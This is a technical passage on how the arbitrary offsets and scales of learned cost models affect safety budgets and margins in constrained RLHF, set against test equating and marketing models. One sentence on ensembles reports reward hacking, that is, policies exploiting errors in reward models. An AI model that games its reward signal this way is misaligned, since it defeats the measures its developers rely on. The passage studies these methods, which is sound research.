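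D(λ) = κ E_x[ln E_ref[e^((r + λh)/κ)]]

The inner average is over the reference policy's responses to one prompt, and κ weights the drift penalty. A developer can therefore sample responses from the reference policy once, score them, find λ, and use λ to train a single policy.

Adding f(x) to the cost changes h by E[f] − f(x), which adds λ(E[f] − f(x)) to each prompt's term. These additions average to zero, so the curve D(λ) and its lowest point stay the same. LARA, Chittepu and colleagues' method for choosing among a frozen model's responses, finds λ from a similar curve but uses an absolute budget. With that budget, the additions average to −λE[f], which tilts the curve and moves its lowest point.

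One version of Huang and colleagues' method, PECAN, needs no cost model. It uses direct preference optimisation to train one policy on the helpfulness comparisons and another, π_safe, on the harm comparisons. The formula that links a policy to its reward then gives

c(x,y) = −κ ln(π_safe(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − κ ln Z(x)

The two policies' probabilities determine the first term. The second term is unknown, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a margin, and we would need its average only to set an absolute budget.

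Huang and colleagues tested MoCAN, the version with explicit reward and cost models, on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4. A negative margin lets the new policy be slightly more harmful than the reference. The cost reductions they predicted before training closely matched those of the trained policies, which nearly met their margins. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimated λ tended to be too high, especially for large margins.

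These margins are in the units of a cost model released by Dai and colleagues, and the results were measured with the same model. The experiment therefore shows that the optimisation works, but not how much harm a margin of 5.4 removes. Evaluation with GPT-4-turbo as an outside judge showed a similar trade-off between helpfulness and safety. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, which the team attributes to errors in the two preliminary policies.

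They also prove that the method tolerates errors in the learned cost. They measure error only in the cost gap between two responses to the same prompt, so a cost model can have any f(x) and still count as perfectly accurate. With high probability, the policy misses its margin by at most an amount proportional to the typical error in these gaps. The theorem assumes that the best policy under the true costs also meets the margin under the learned ones. Du and colleagues object that this assumption is hard to verify. The objection is fair, because the best policy often meets its margin exactly, so a small error in the learned gaps could make it miss the margin under the learned costs.

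### Comparing whole distributions

An average can fall while the worst responses get worse. Chittepu and colleagues address this with Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the two policies' costs at every quantile. The quantile Q(0.9), for example, is the cost that 90% of a policy's responses do not exceed. The new policy's costs are stochastically smaller than the reference's if

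Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1

This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. Adding one constant to all costs or changing their unit does not affect it. Neither does stretching some gaps between costs and shrinking others, as long as the order of the costs stays the same. The condition therefore avoids errors in the relative sizes of the gaps, which can distort an average.

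RAD's actual constraint is looser. It adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the new policy is better and requires the total to reach a margin:

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ m

Adding the same constant to every cost still has no effect, but the margin again depends on the scale of the costs. The constraint also ignores quantiles where the new policy is worse. Suppose every response from the reference costs 0, while half of the new policy's responses cost −20 and half cost +30. The better half contributes 10 to the total, which meets a margin of 10, although the average cost has risen by 5. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint doesn't guarantee dominance, and report that the ignored gaps typically shrink towards zero during training.

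Per-prompt offsets don't cancel in RAD, because it pools the costs from all prompts before finding the quantiles. Suppose there are two equally common prompts:

| | Reference: prompt 1 | Reference: prompt 2 | New policy: prompt 1 | New policy: prompt 2 | RAD's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 lowered by 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the pooled costs of the two policies are identical. In the second, the new policy's costs are 3 lower in the upper half of the distribution and 3 higher in the lower half, and RAD counts only the improvement. The difference in average cost is zero in both rows. Finding quantiles separately for each prompt would remove the problem, but it would require many responses per prompt, and RAD samples two per prompt during training.

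RAD can also give some quantiles more weight than others. If all the weight is on the top 10%, the constraint applies to the average cost of the worst tenth of responses, known in finance as conditional value at risk. If the new policy's costs are stochastically smaller, meeting the weighted constraint guarantees that the corresponding risk measure falls by at least m.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and a margin of 10, then tested the policies on HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful prompts. GPT-4o-mini compared the responses directly, so no offset could affect the results. Every version beat the reference policy, winning 67% to 77% of comparisons and losing 11% to 25%. Against Safe RLHF with a threshold of −10, the equally weighted version won 38% and lost 40%. This near tie is unsurprising because both methods required roughly the same reduction in average cost. Five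 of the other six versions won more often than they lost, by 4 to 10 percentage points. These leads are modest, and several were no larger than the variation between three training runs.

### Limiting the chance of being worse

The unit can be removed too, by limiting how often annotators would judge the new policy's response more harmful than the reference's response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the constraint is

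E[σ(c(x,y) − c(x,y′))] ≤ q

where y comes from the new policy, y′ comes from the reference, and q is the highest permitted probability. The offset f(x) cancels inside the brackets. The scale is no longer a problem because the comparisons measure this probability directly. A developer could also skip the cost model and estimate the probability by asking annotators to compare fresh responses from the two policies.

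In the toy case with a reference at p = 0.8, the probability is 0.5 + 0.482(p − 0.8). It is 50% when the new policy matches the reference and about 11% when the new policy always refuses. A limit of 26% permits p up to about 0.3, as the margin of 2 does.

This limit still depends on the annotators, because noisier annotators bring every probability closer to 50%. The table shows how a real change in their consistency would affect the two kinds of budget if the responses stayed the same.

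| Annotators' consistency | Learned gap | Highest p, margin of 2 | Highest p, limit of 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | None | 0.17 |
| Original | 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Double | 8 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The probability limit changes less, and it hardly changes at all once annotators nearly always agree.

The usual training procedure can enforce this limit. For each response y, one can define a new cost

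w(x,y) = E_ref[σ(c(x,y) − c(x,y′))]

which is the chance that annotators would judge y worse than a random response from the reference. The constraint is then E[w] ≤ q, an ordinary budget on an average. In the toy case, w is about 0.60 for the full answer and 0.11 for the refusal. Since w always lies between 0 and 1, a high-confidence test like HC-RLHF's could use Hoeffding's inequality, and an offset in c would not change what the test guaranteed.

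The disadvantage is that a probability barely reflects how much worse a response is. Suppose the new policy's cost is 1 lower than the reference's on 90% of prompts and 20 higher on the other 10%. Annotators would judge the new policy's response worse in about 34% of comparisons, so a limit of 35% would accept the policy. Its average cost is 1.1 higher, so even a margin of 0 would reject it. A developer worried about rare, severe harm would need a margin as well, or separate limits for the most dangerous topics.

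Huang et al. and Chittepu et al. both evaluate their finished models by comparing them with the reference policy, but neither uses the resulting probability as the training constraint.

### A refusal as the reference response

The reference can also be a single response, such as a standard refusal. The cost of a response then becomes

c(x,y) − c(x, refusal)

and zero means "as harmful as refusing". Models A and B, which gave the poison instructions costs of 4 and −3, both placed them 4 above the refusal to the same prompt, so the new cost is 4 under either one.

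In the toy case, the full answer now costs 4, the refusal costs 0 and the average is 4p. A budget of 1 allows p up to 0.25 whatever the offset, but doubling the costs lowers that limit to 0.125. Any positive budget is feasible, because a policy that always refuses has a cost of 0. With an absolute budget, an offset of +3 left no feasible policy. Du and colleagues assume in their convergence proof that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget, and they suggest a model that refuses harmful questions as an example.

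For this to work, the cost model has to score refusals accurately, so the standard refusal should appear in the training comparisons for many kinds of prompt. A budget across prompts also assumes that refusing is equally harmless for every prompt. Refusing to explain how to make a poison does little harm, but refusing to tell someone what to do after swallowing one could be deadly. Good emergency advice would have a large negative cost relative to refusing, which could offset harmful answers to other prompts when costs are averaged.

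Economists use a similar reference, called the outside option, when they set the utility of buying nothing to zero. Zero then corresponds to something people can choose, so a product has negative utility if shoppers usually choose to buy nothing over it. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is giving the user no help. Annotators could compare each response with that outcome, although "no more harmful than no help" is a stricter standard than "acceptable".

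### Finding zero by combining items

Psychologists looked for a zero point that did not depend on choosing a reference item, and *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) presents three methods that may locate one.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had already proposed a solution in a 1952 lecture. Thurstone's *The Measurement of Value* describes an experiment, then in progress, that asked several hundred people to choose among possible birthday presents. Some questions compared single gifts, and others asked whether a person would rather have gifts A and B together or gift C alone. Thurstone and Lyle Jones published on the method in 1957, in *The Rational Origin for Measuring Subjective Values*.

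The combined gifts reveal the offset if their values add up. Suppose comparisons give every item, single or combined, its true value plus an unknown constant k. The learned values of A and B then add up to v_A + v_B + 2k, while the learned value of the combination is v_A + v_B + k. Subtracting gives

k = u_A + u_B − u_AB

where u stands for a learned value. If A, B and the combination have learned values of 7, 6 and 9, then k is 4, and the true values are 3, 2 and 5. Comparing fragments of different lengths reveals the constant per step in the same way, because the longer fragment contains more copies of it.

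The result depends on additivity. If the combination were really worth 4.5 instead of 5, its learned value would be 8.5 and the estimate of k would be 4.5. Thurstone expected diminishing returns to be too small to notice with only four or five gifts. Gulliksen's *Measurement of Subjective Values* (1956) tested four rules for predicting the value of combined foods from the values of their parts. A rule with diminishing returns fitted best, but not much better than simple addition.

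Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960), in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, used choices between lotteries to measure the value of four birthday gifts relative to receiving nothing. For example, if a person finds gift B as attractive as an even chance of gift A or nothing, B is worth half as much as A. Their results agreed with the earlier experiment on both the zero and the unit. Because the two methods make different assumptions, their agreement on the zero is good evidence that additivity held approximately for these gifts.

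Harm is less likely to be additive. A second copy of a poison recipe adds hardly any harm, and two halves of a recipe may be dangerous together even if each is useless alone. Annotators could still judge combinations of unrelated harms, such as a leaked address and bad medical advice. Zero on the resulting scale would mean "adds no harm", so a developer willing to tolerate some harm would need a positive budget.

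### When the reference is unsafe

How much harm a relative budget allows depends on how safe the reference is. In the toy case, a margin of 2 still allows harmful full answers 30% of the time. The same margin would allow none if the reference gave such answers half the time, and no policy could meet it if the reference gave them 40% of the time. If the reference is a model like Alpaca-7B, whose responses are harmful 53% of the time, a policy can improve on it considerably and still be unsafe.

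If the developer replaces the reference after each round of training and tolerates small increases in cost, those increases can accumulate. Ten rounds that each allow an increase of 0.5 could raise the average cost by 5, even though every round met its limit. Keeping the original reference throughout would prevent this.

A labelled sample of the reference's responses can turn the relative budget into an absolute one. If the labels show that the reference has an average cost of a, a margin of m is the same as a budget of

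b = a − m

In the toy case, a is 1.2, so a developer who wants an average of at most 0 should choose a margin of 1.2. This allows p up to 0.5, the same limit as a correct budget of 0. Huang and colleagues give the same conversion for safety scores. A developer could estimate a with Du and colleagues' labelling procedure, and annotators would only have to label one fixed policy once, instead of a new policy at every update of λ. The labels and comparisons would still have to share a unit, and unanimous labels would still cause the same difficulties.

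The labels have to cover the prompts to which the budget applies. A different mix of prompts can change the reference's true average, and then the old value of a would no longer give the intended absolute limit, although the margin would remain free of offsets. Absolute limits for medicine and weapons would each need a separate labelled sample.

A limit on the chance that the new policy's response is worse than the reference's can also cap the share of unsafe responses, though less directly. Suppose annotators may answer "equally harmful" and always judge an unsafe response worse than a safe one. Whenever the new policy's response is unsafe, either the reference's response to that prompt is also unsafe or the new response is worse. The new policy's unsafe share is therefore at most the reference's unsafe share plus the share of comparisons in which the new response is worse. If those shares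 are 2% and 3%, at most 5% of the new policy's responses are unsafe. With a reference as unsafe as Alpaca-7B, the cap would be above 53% and of little use.

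## Comparing separately trained cost models

The offset cancels out of a relative budget when the same cost model scores both policies. But developers often retrain their cost models, and researchers often compare their results with scores from another group's model. The offset and scale depend on the annotators, the data and the training settings, so an average cost of −3 may correspond to very different amounts of harm under two models.

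Suppose model A gives three responses costs of −2, 0 and 2, and model B gives the same responses costs of 1, 2 and 3. Both models rank the responses in the same order and place the middle one halfway between the others. But the average cost is 0 under A and 2 under B, so the responses as a group would meet a budget of 0 under A but not under B.

| What one compares | Does the comparison mean anything? |
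|---|---|
| Order of responses to the same prompt | Yes |
| Accuracy on the same held-out comparisons | Yes |
| Order of responses to different prompts | Only if comparisons or labels connected the prompts |
| Which responses have a cost above 0 | Only if safety labels fixed both zeros |
| Average costs, budgets and margins | Only after a conversion |

Two cost models' accuracies are comparable only if they are measured on the same pairs. Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on all three rounds of Safe RLHF data, and it was a few points less accurate at picking the more harmful response than the single-round models. However, its test pairs were a balanced mixture from all three rounds, so it may not have been a worse model.

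Two equally accurate models can also rank new responses differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size for each task, using five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed and five fine-tuning seeds for each run. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first, out of 16 for each prompt, more than half the time. When pairs of models ranked five responses to each prompt, their rankings became less similar as reinforcement learning changed the policy, especially when the drift penalty was weak. Offsets can't explain these differences, because each ranking compared responses to the same prompt.

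### The three budgets in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of their three rounds and used budgets of 0, −3 and −3. Safety labels tied each model's zero to the annotators' border between safe and unsafe, so a budget of 0 would have had a similar meaning in every round. The meaning of a budget of −3 also depends on the model's unit of cost, which the labels don't fix.

The penalty on large outputs partly determines the unit. Its weight was 0 in the first round and 0.01 in the other two, so a cost of −3 from the first model probably represented a smaller difference in harm than −3 from the second. The second and third rounds used the same weight, but their cost models learned from different prompts and from the responses of different policies, so a budget of −3 need not mean the same thing in both rounds.

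The models' accuracy at telling safe from unsafe responses gives a rough idea of how much the unit may have changed. If a model's probabilities were accurate and every response's cost were equally far from zero, the first round's accuracy of 95.6% would imply costs of about ±3.1, the second round's 84.5% about ±1.7, and the third round's 85.9% about ±1.8. By this crude measure, −3 was the cost of a typical safe response in the first round but was far below that of a typical safe response in the later rounds. The estimates for the second and third rounds are nearly equal, so their budgets may have been close in practice. Scoring one set of responses with both models would test this.

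To assess each new policy quickly and by consistent criteria, Dai and colleagues used the unified model, trained on data from all three rounds, to score responses to the same prompts from the starting model and all three trained policies. This avoided the problem because all four policies' scores had the same offset and unit. The starting model's costs were split almost evenly around zero, which fits the 53% of its responses that annotators judged harmful. Costs fell over the first two rounds, while the third mainly raised the reward.

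The unified model could not have replaced the separate ones during training, because the data for the third round didn't exist until the second round had produced a policy. Each round's data included responses from the latest policy, and from the second round onward, researchers also added prompts they had written to attack it.

### How later papers report Beaver costs

Dai and colleagues called their policies Beaver, and other researchers now use the released Beaver cost models as safety judges. However, "Beaver cost" refers to more than one scale. In a single experiment, Du and colleagues used the unified model to measure the policy's average cost for updating λ and another version, Beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, to score the finished policies.

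| Budget (unified model) | Average cost (v1.0 model) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

The budget and the average cost are on different scales, so the large gaps between them for the last three policies don't show that those policies are over budget. Raising the budget by 0.2 raised the average cost by 8.1. The v1.0 model may have a much wider unit, or training may have been very sensitive to the budget, since it lasted only 20 steps. The policies' average costs under the unified model would help distinguish these explanations, but the table doesn't include them. The table does support Du and colleagues' conclusion that a looser budget produces a more helpful and more harmful policy.

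Du and colleagues chose a budget of 1.495 because it gave a good balance between the two scores. If the model's zero were correct, this budget would be very loose, because annotators would call about 82% of responses with a cost of 1.495 unsafe. A positive offset could explain why such a budget was useful, and Pandit and colleagues also found signs of one when they tested Safe RLHF's cost model.

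Papers also process the scores differently. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses the unified model but reverses the sign, so a cost of −4.71 appears as a harmlessness score of 4.71. It also allows responses of up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Dai and colleagues trained each round's cost model on texts of at most 512 tokens.

*SEDATE* (2026), which tests a safety method in several languages, divides each Beaver cost by the length of the response and reports the average change from the unmodified model. Subtracting the unmodified model's score would normally remove an offset, but dividing by length first prevents this when the two responses differ in length. Suppose the original response has 100 tokens, the new one has 20, and they are equally harmful, each with a true cost of −2. The scores are −0.02 and −0.1, so the new response looks safer. With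 an offset of +4, both costs become 2 and the scores become 0.02 and 0.1, so the new response looks more harmful.

*SafeMath* (2026) splits each solution to a maths problem into steps, scores every step with a Beaver cost model and adds the scores. An offset of 0.5 per step would add 2 to the total for a four-step solution and 5 to the total for a ten-step one. An offset per step distorts the total cost of a robot's episode in the same way. Even if the zero were correct, ten harmless steps scored −1 each would total −10 and look safer than four such steps, which would total −4. The paper also reports human judgements of safety, which avoid this problem.

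*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) uses the Beaver models as its main judges, partly because a company can change a closed model without telling anyone. Scores from an open model are reproducible if researchers name the exact version. The paper also checks the judges against human annotations of 100 responses. Such a check can show whether a judge orders or classifies responses correctly, but it provides little information about the unit of cost.

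Comparisons within a paper are sound if the same cost model scores every policy. Chittepu and colleagues used one cost model for both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, so adding a constant to its scores could not change which policy had the lower average cost. But their strictest budget, −12, is not necessarily stricter than the −3 in Dai and colleagues' work, because the two budgets apply to different cost models.

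### Linking two models with shared responses

To carry a budget from one cost model to another, a developer can score the same responses with both models and fit a line,

A = a·B + k

where a is the slope and k is the intercept. In the example at the start of this section, A gives −2, 0 and 2 where B gives 1, 2 and 3. The line is A = 2B − 4, or A = 2(B − 2), and it converts every quantity the developer needs:

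| | Under A | Conversion | Under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0 | (b + 4)/2 | 2 |
| Margin below a reference policy | 2 | m/2 | 1 |
| Multiplier λ | 0.25 | 2λ | 0.5 |

The intercept matters only for the budget, because it cancels from a margin and doesn't affect the best policy for a fixed λ.

Suppose one policy averages −0.5 under A and another averages 0.5 under B. Converting the second average to A's scale gives 2(0.5 − 2) = −3, so the second policy is safer by 2.5 of A's units, even though its unconverted average cost is higher.

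If both models and all the responses are still available, rescoring everything with one model is simpler than linking. Linking is useful when only the old averages survive, or when the developer wants to train a new policy against a new cost model without changing the budget. If A was trained with safety labels and B only on comparisons, linking also gives B a zero that separates safe from unsafe responses without new labels, though any error in A's zero carries over to B.

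Real scores scatter around the line, so the fitting method matters. Suppose A's scores on the shared responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 4, B's have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the correlation is 0.8. The developer wants to convert a budget of −4 from A to B.

| Method | Slope a | Budget under B |
|---|---|---|
| Regression that predicts A from B | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Match the means and standard deviations | 2 | 0 |
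| Regression that predicts B from A | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Regression pulls predictions towards the mean, so regressing A on B gives a different line from regressing B on A. Matching the means and standard deviations gives the same line in both directions, which makes it the natural choice for converting units. Regressing A on B is better for predicting a policy's average under A from its scores under B, as long as the policy's responses resemble the shared ones. With 400 independent shared responses, that regression line would have a standard error of about 0.12 in A's units at its centre, so the choice of method can matter more than sampling error.

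### Parallels in testing and marketing

Exam boards have a similar problem when two groups of students take different versions of a test. A higher average may mean that the students were better or that the questions were easier. The boards therefore put some of the same questions in both versions and use them to place the scores on one scale, a procedure called test equating.

The Rasch model, a standard model of test answers, is mathematically similar to a cost model. It gives the chance of a correct answer as σ(ability − difficulty), which is the Bradley-Terry model with a student compared with a question. Adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty leaves these probabilities unchanged, so two separately fitted tests can have different offsets. More general models, in which some questions separate strong students from weak ones more sharply than others, also leave the scale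 undetermined.

One common way to link two tests is to match the mean and standard deviation of the shared questions' difficulties. Another, called concurrent calibration, is to fit all the data together. Dai and colleagues' unified model works in much the same way. Exam boards also try to choose shared questions that represent the whole test, and drop any question whose difficulty has changed, perhaps because it leaked.

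Marketing researchers run into the scale problem when they compare groups of customers. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, Swait and Louviere (1993) pointed out that the scale of utility in a logit model is inversely related to the variance of the random errors, which researchers did not generally recognise. Two groups with the same tastes can therefore have different estimated weights because one group chose less consistently.

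Suppose two groups of annotators judge harm by whether a response gives working instructions, targets a named person and includes a warning. If the first group's weights for these features are 2, 1 and −0.6 and the second group's are 1, 0.5 and −0.3, the groups agree about the features' relative importance. The second group may just be half as consistent. If its weights were 1, 1 and −0.3, no change of scale would make the two sets match, and the groups would disagree about how much targeting a person matters relative to the other features.

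In the usual test, the researcher first fits both groups with one set of weights and an extra scale factor for the second group. If this fits almost as well as separate weights, the groups' tastes agree up to scale, and the researcher can then test whether the scale factor differs from 1. A developer could use the same method to train a single cost model on several groups of annotators, with a separate consistency β for each group. The developer has to fix one group's β, because the comparisons determine only the ratios between the groups' βs.

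### When a line is not enough

Per-prompt offsets can make two models look as if they disagree when they don't. Suppose B's scores equal A's plus 3 on medical prompts and A's minus 3 on weapons prompts:

| Response | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, less harmful | −2 | 1 |
| Medicine, more harmful | 0 | 3 |
| Weapons, less harmful | 2 | −1 |
| Weapons, more harmful | 4 | 1 |

The slope is 1 within each topic, but a regression that predicts A from B on all four responses has a slope of −0.5, as if responses that B scores as more harmful were less harmful under A. The developer can find the correct slope from the score differences between several responses to each prompt, because the offsets cancel. The developer then needs a separate intercept for each topic, or an average intercept that holds only for one mix of prompts.

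The relation between the two models' costs may also be nonlinear. Exam boards can handle this by matching percentiles, so that the 90th percentile on one test corresponds to the 90th on the other. This works for individual scores, but a budget limits an average. Suppose A's cost is the square of B's for responses that cost zero or more under B. One policy's responses all cost 1 under B, while half of another's cost 0 and half cost 2. Both policies average 1 under B, but under A they average 1 and 2. A budget of 1.5 on A's average would allow the first policy and rule out the second, which no budget on B's average can do. The developer would have to convert each response's cost to A's scale before averaging.

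The scores of two cost models can be related by a curve, or have no stable relation, even if both models learn from unlimited judgements by the same annotators. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the training data contain. For example, suppose annotators judge P worse than Q, Q worse than R, and P worse than R, each with log-odds of 1. Given the first two comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model requires log-odds of 2 for the third, so it can't fit all three.

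If nearly all the sampled responses are P, most comparisons between different responses include P. The best fit then puts both Q and R about 1 below P, so the costs of P, Q and R are roughly 1, 0 and 0. If nearly all the sampled responses are R, the costs are roughly 1, 1 and 0. No increasing function turns one set into the other, because each model assigns different costs to two responses that have equal costs in the other. In Safe RLHF, each round's responses came from a different policy, so its cost models could differ in this way.

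The shared responses must also resemble those the budget will apply to. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models agreed less as the policy changed, so a line fitted to the old policy's responses may fail for the new one. In the earlier example, the learned cost was too low for the worst response but matched the true cost on the four milder ones. A line fitted to those four would fit them exactly, yet over all five responses the true cost averaged 0.8 and the learned cost averaged −0.6. Shared responses should therefore include very harmful ones and some from the policy that the developer is training.

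### Combining models in an ensemble

Some developers train several cost models and combine their scores, so that one model's mistake does less damage. A cautious rule takes the highest cost that any member gives, or the lowest reward. Suppose two cost models disagree about two responses to the same prompt:

| | Response P | Response Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Highest cost | 2 | 1 |
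| Highest cost after adding 5 to model 1 | 4 | 6 |

Without an offset, the rule favours Q. With an offset of 5, model 1 always gives the highest cost, so the ensemble uses model 1's costs and favours P. Averaging the models' costs would avoid this problem, because the offset would raise both responses' averages equally.

Eisenstein and colleagues introduced their centring penalty to remove such offsets. They note that models trained on judgements of single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, need no such adjustment. Their ensembles of five models reduced reward hacking (the exploitation of a reward model's errors) compared with single models, particularly when the members came from different pretraining runs. The ensembles did not eliminate it, because all five members sometimes made the same mistake. Taking the minimum score worked less well overall than the other rules they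 tried, including the mean and the median.

Centring also leaves the members' costs on different scales. If one member's costs are twice as spread out as the others', that member will usually set the maximum whenever the models agree that a response is harmful. *DARC* (2026), which chooses among a language model's candidate responses, removes differences in both shift and scale. For each prompt, it takes each scoring model's scores, subtracts their mean across all the candidates and divides by their standard deviation, then combines the scores across models.

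This normalisation is reasonable for choosing among responses to one prompt, but the resulting scores can't be used to check whether a policy meets a cost budget. Zero now means "average for these candidates", so even if every candidate gives instructions for making a poison, the least harmful one gets a negative normalised cost. The average over the candidates is zero on every prompt, however dangerous the policy is, so any policy would exactly meet a budget of 0.

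### Normalising several rewards during training

The same kind of normalisation is now common in reinforcement learning. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The policy then gives responses with positive advantages more often. Developers usually sum multiple rewards before this step, and the reward with the widest spread can dominate the total.

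*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. In its example, two responses are each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. GRPO gives the responses advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although in the second case the better response satisfies both goals. With separate normalisation, the advantages are twice as large in the second case as in the first. The method also raised accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, by up to 6.3% over GRPO, and kept more responses short.

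Normalising each reward separately removes its unit and its offset, including any per-prompt offset. *GDPO* also describes a rule that grants an easy reward only if a harder one reaches a threshold t. That threshold applies to the raw score, so if the harder reward is a Bradley-Terry model, the threshold has the same problem as a budget. The rewards in the paper's tool-calling test come from fixed rules, such as whether an answer has the right format, so their zero and unit have a clear meaning.

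*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) applies the method to a learned reward. It trains an image generator on two rewards, a Bradley-Terry model of people's preferences and a checklist of 0-or-1 judgements about whether the image matches the request. Adding the two rewards directly often worked badly because their scales differed. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while normalising each separately improved both.

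*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) points out that dividing each reward by its own spread changes the weights the developer chose and can change which response scores best. Suppose one response has a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.1, and another has 0 for both. With a cost weight λ of 1, the raw combined scores are 9.9 and 0. After separate normalisation, the difference in cost counts as much as the difference in reward, so the two responses tie. If λ is 1.1, the second response wins after normalisation. The paper instead keeps the combined reward and sets a minimum for the standard deviation in the denominator, which prevents tiny differences from producing large advantages.

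*CorrGRPO* (2026) also keeps the combined reward. Its denominator uses the correlations between rewards instead of their covariances, which reduces the influence of large-scale rewards on the size of the update. The numerator is still the sum of the raw rewards, so changing one reward's unit still changes the trade-off.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use a budget and normalise each component separately before applying the multipliers. They show that normalising r − λc as a whole makes each component's effective weight depend on the standard deviation of the combination. Raising the multiplier on one cost then also changes the effective weights of the reward and the other costs.

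Their method uses normalised costs only to update the policy. It updates λ by comparing the raw average cost with the budget. Each cost is 1 if the behaviour breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the average is the violation rate, and a budget of 0.01 allows a rate of 1%. In a simulated grid with lava and a limited battery, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, this method kept violation rates closer to the limits than normalising after combining the reward and costs, with equal or better task performance.

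Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation changes the original Lagrangian objective. It makes a violation count for more when it is rare. If one of eight responses breaks the rule, its normalised cost is about 3.0 higher than the others', but if four do, the difference is 2. A developer with a learned cost model could likewise use normalised costs to update the policy and costs from an anchored or linked model to update λ.

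### Distances between reward functions

Researchers have also designed distances that measure how much two reward functions differ. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, first removes any potential shaping, which for single responses means removing per-prompt offsets. It then calculates

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is 0 if one is a positive multiple of the other and 1 if one is the exact reverse. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances from 2023, also removes shaping and scale. A small STARC distance guarantees that a policy that does well under one reward doesn't do badly under the other.

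Kaufmann and colleagues propose a related measure, the Pearson Distance Correlation. It is the correlation, across many pairs of items, between the sizes of the cost gaps under the two models. It does not depend on the direction of each gap, so a model that reversed every cost would still score a perfect 1. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside accuracy.

These measures suit a developer who only wants to maximise a reward, but they discard the offset and scale needed to set a budget. Models A and B have an EPIC distance of 0 and a Pearson Distance Correlation of 1, but a budget of 0 has different effects under each. The toy case's four cost models differ only in their offsets, so they are also at distance 0 from one another, but a budget of 0 permits different policies under each.

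For a budget, the relevant error is the gap between a policy's average cost under A and its average under B after conversion,

E[A] − (a·E[B] + k)

A developer can measure the error in converting another model's scores to cost model A's scale by fitting a line on one set of responses and then scoring fresh responses from several policies with both models. If A's budget is 0 and a policy's average converted score is −0.3, an error of 0.1 doesn't affect the decision, but an error of 0.5 could mean that the policy is over budget.
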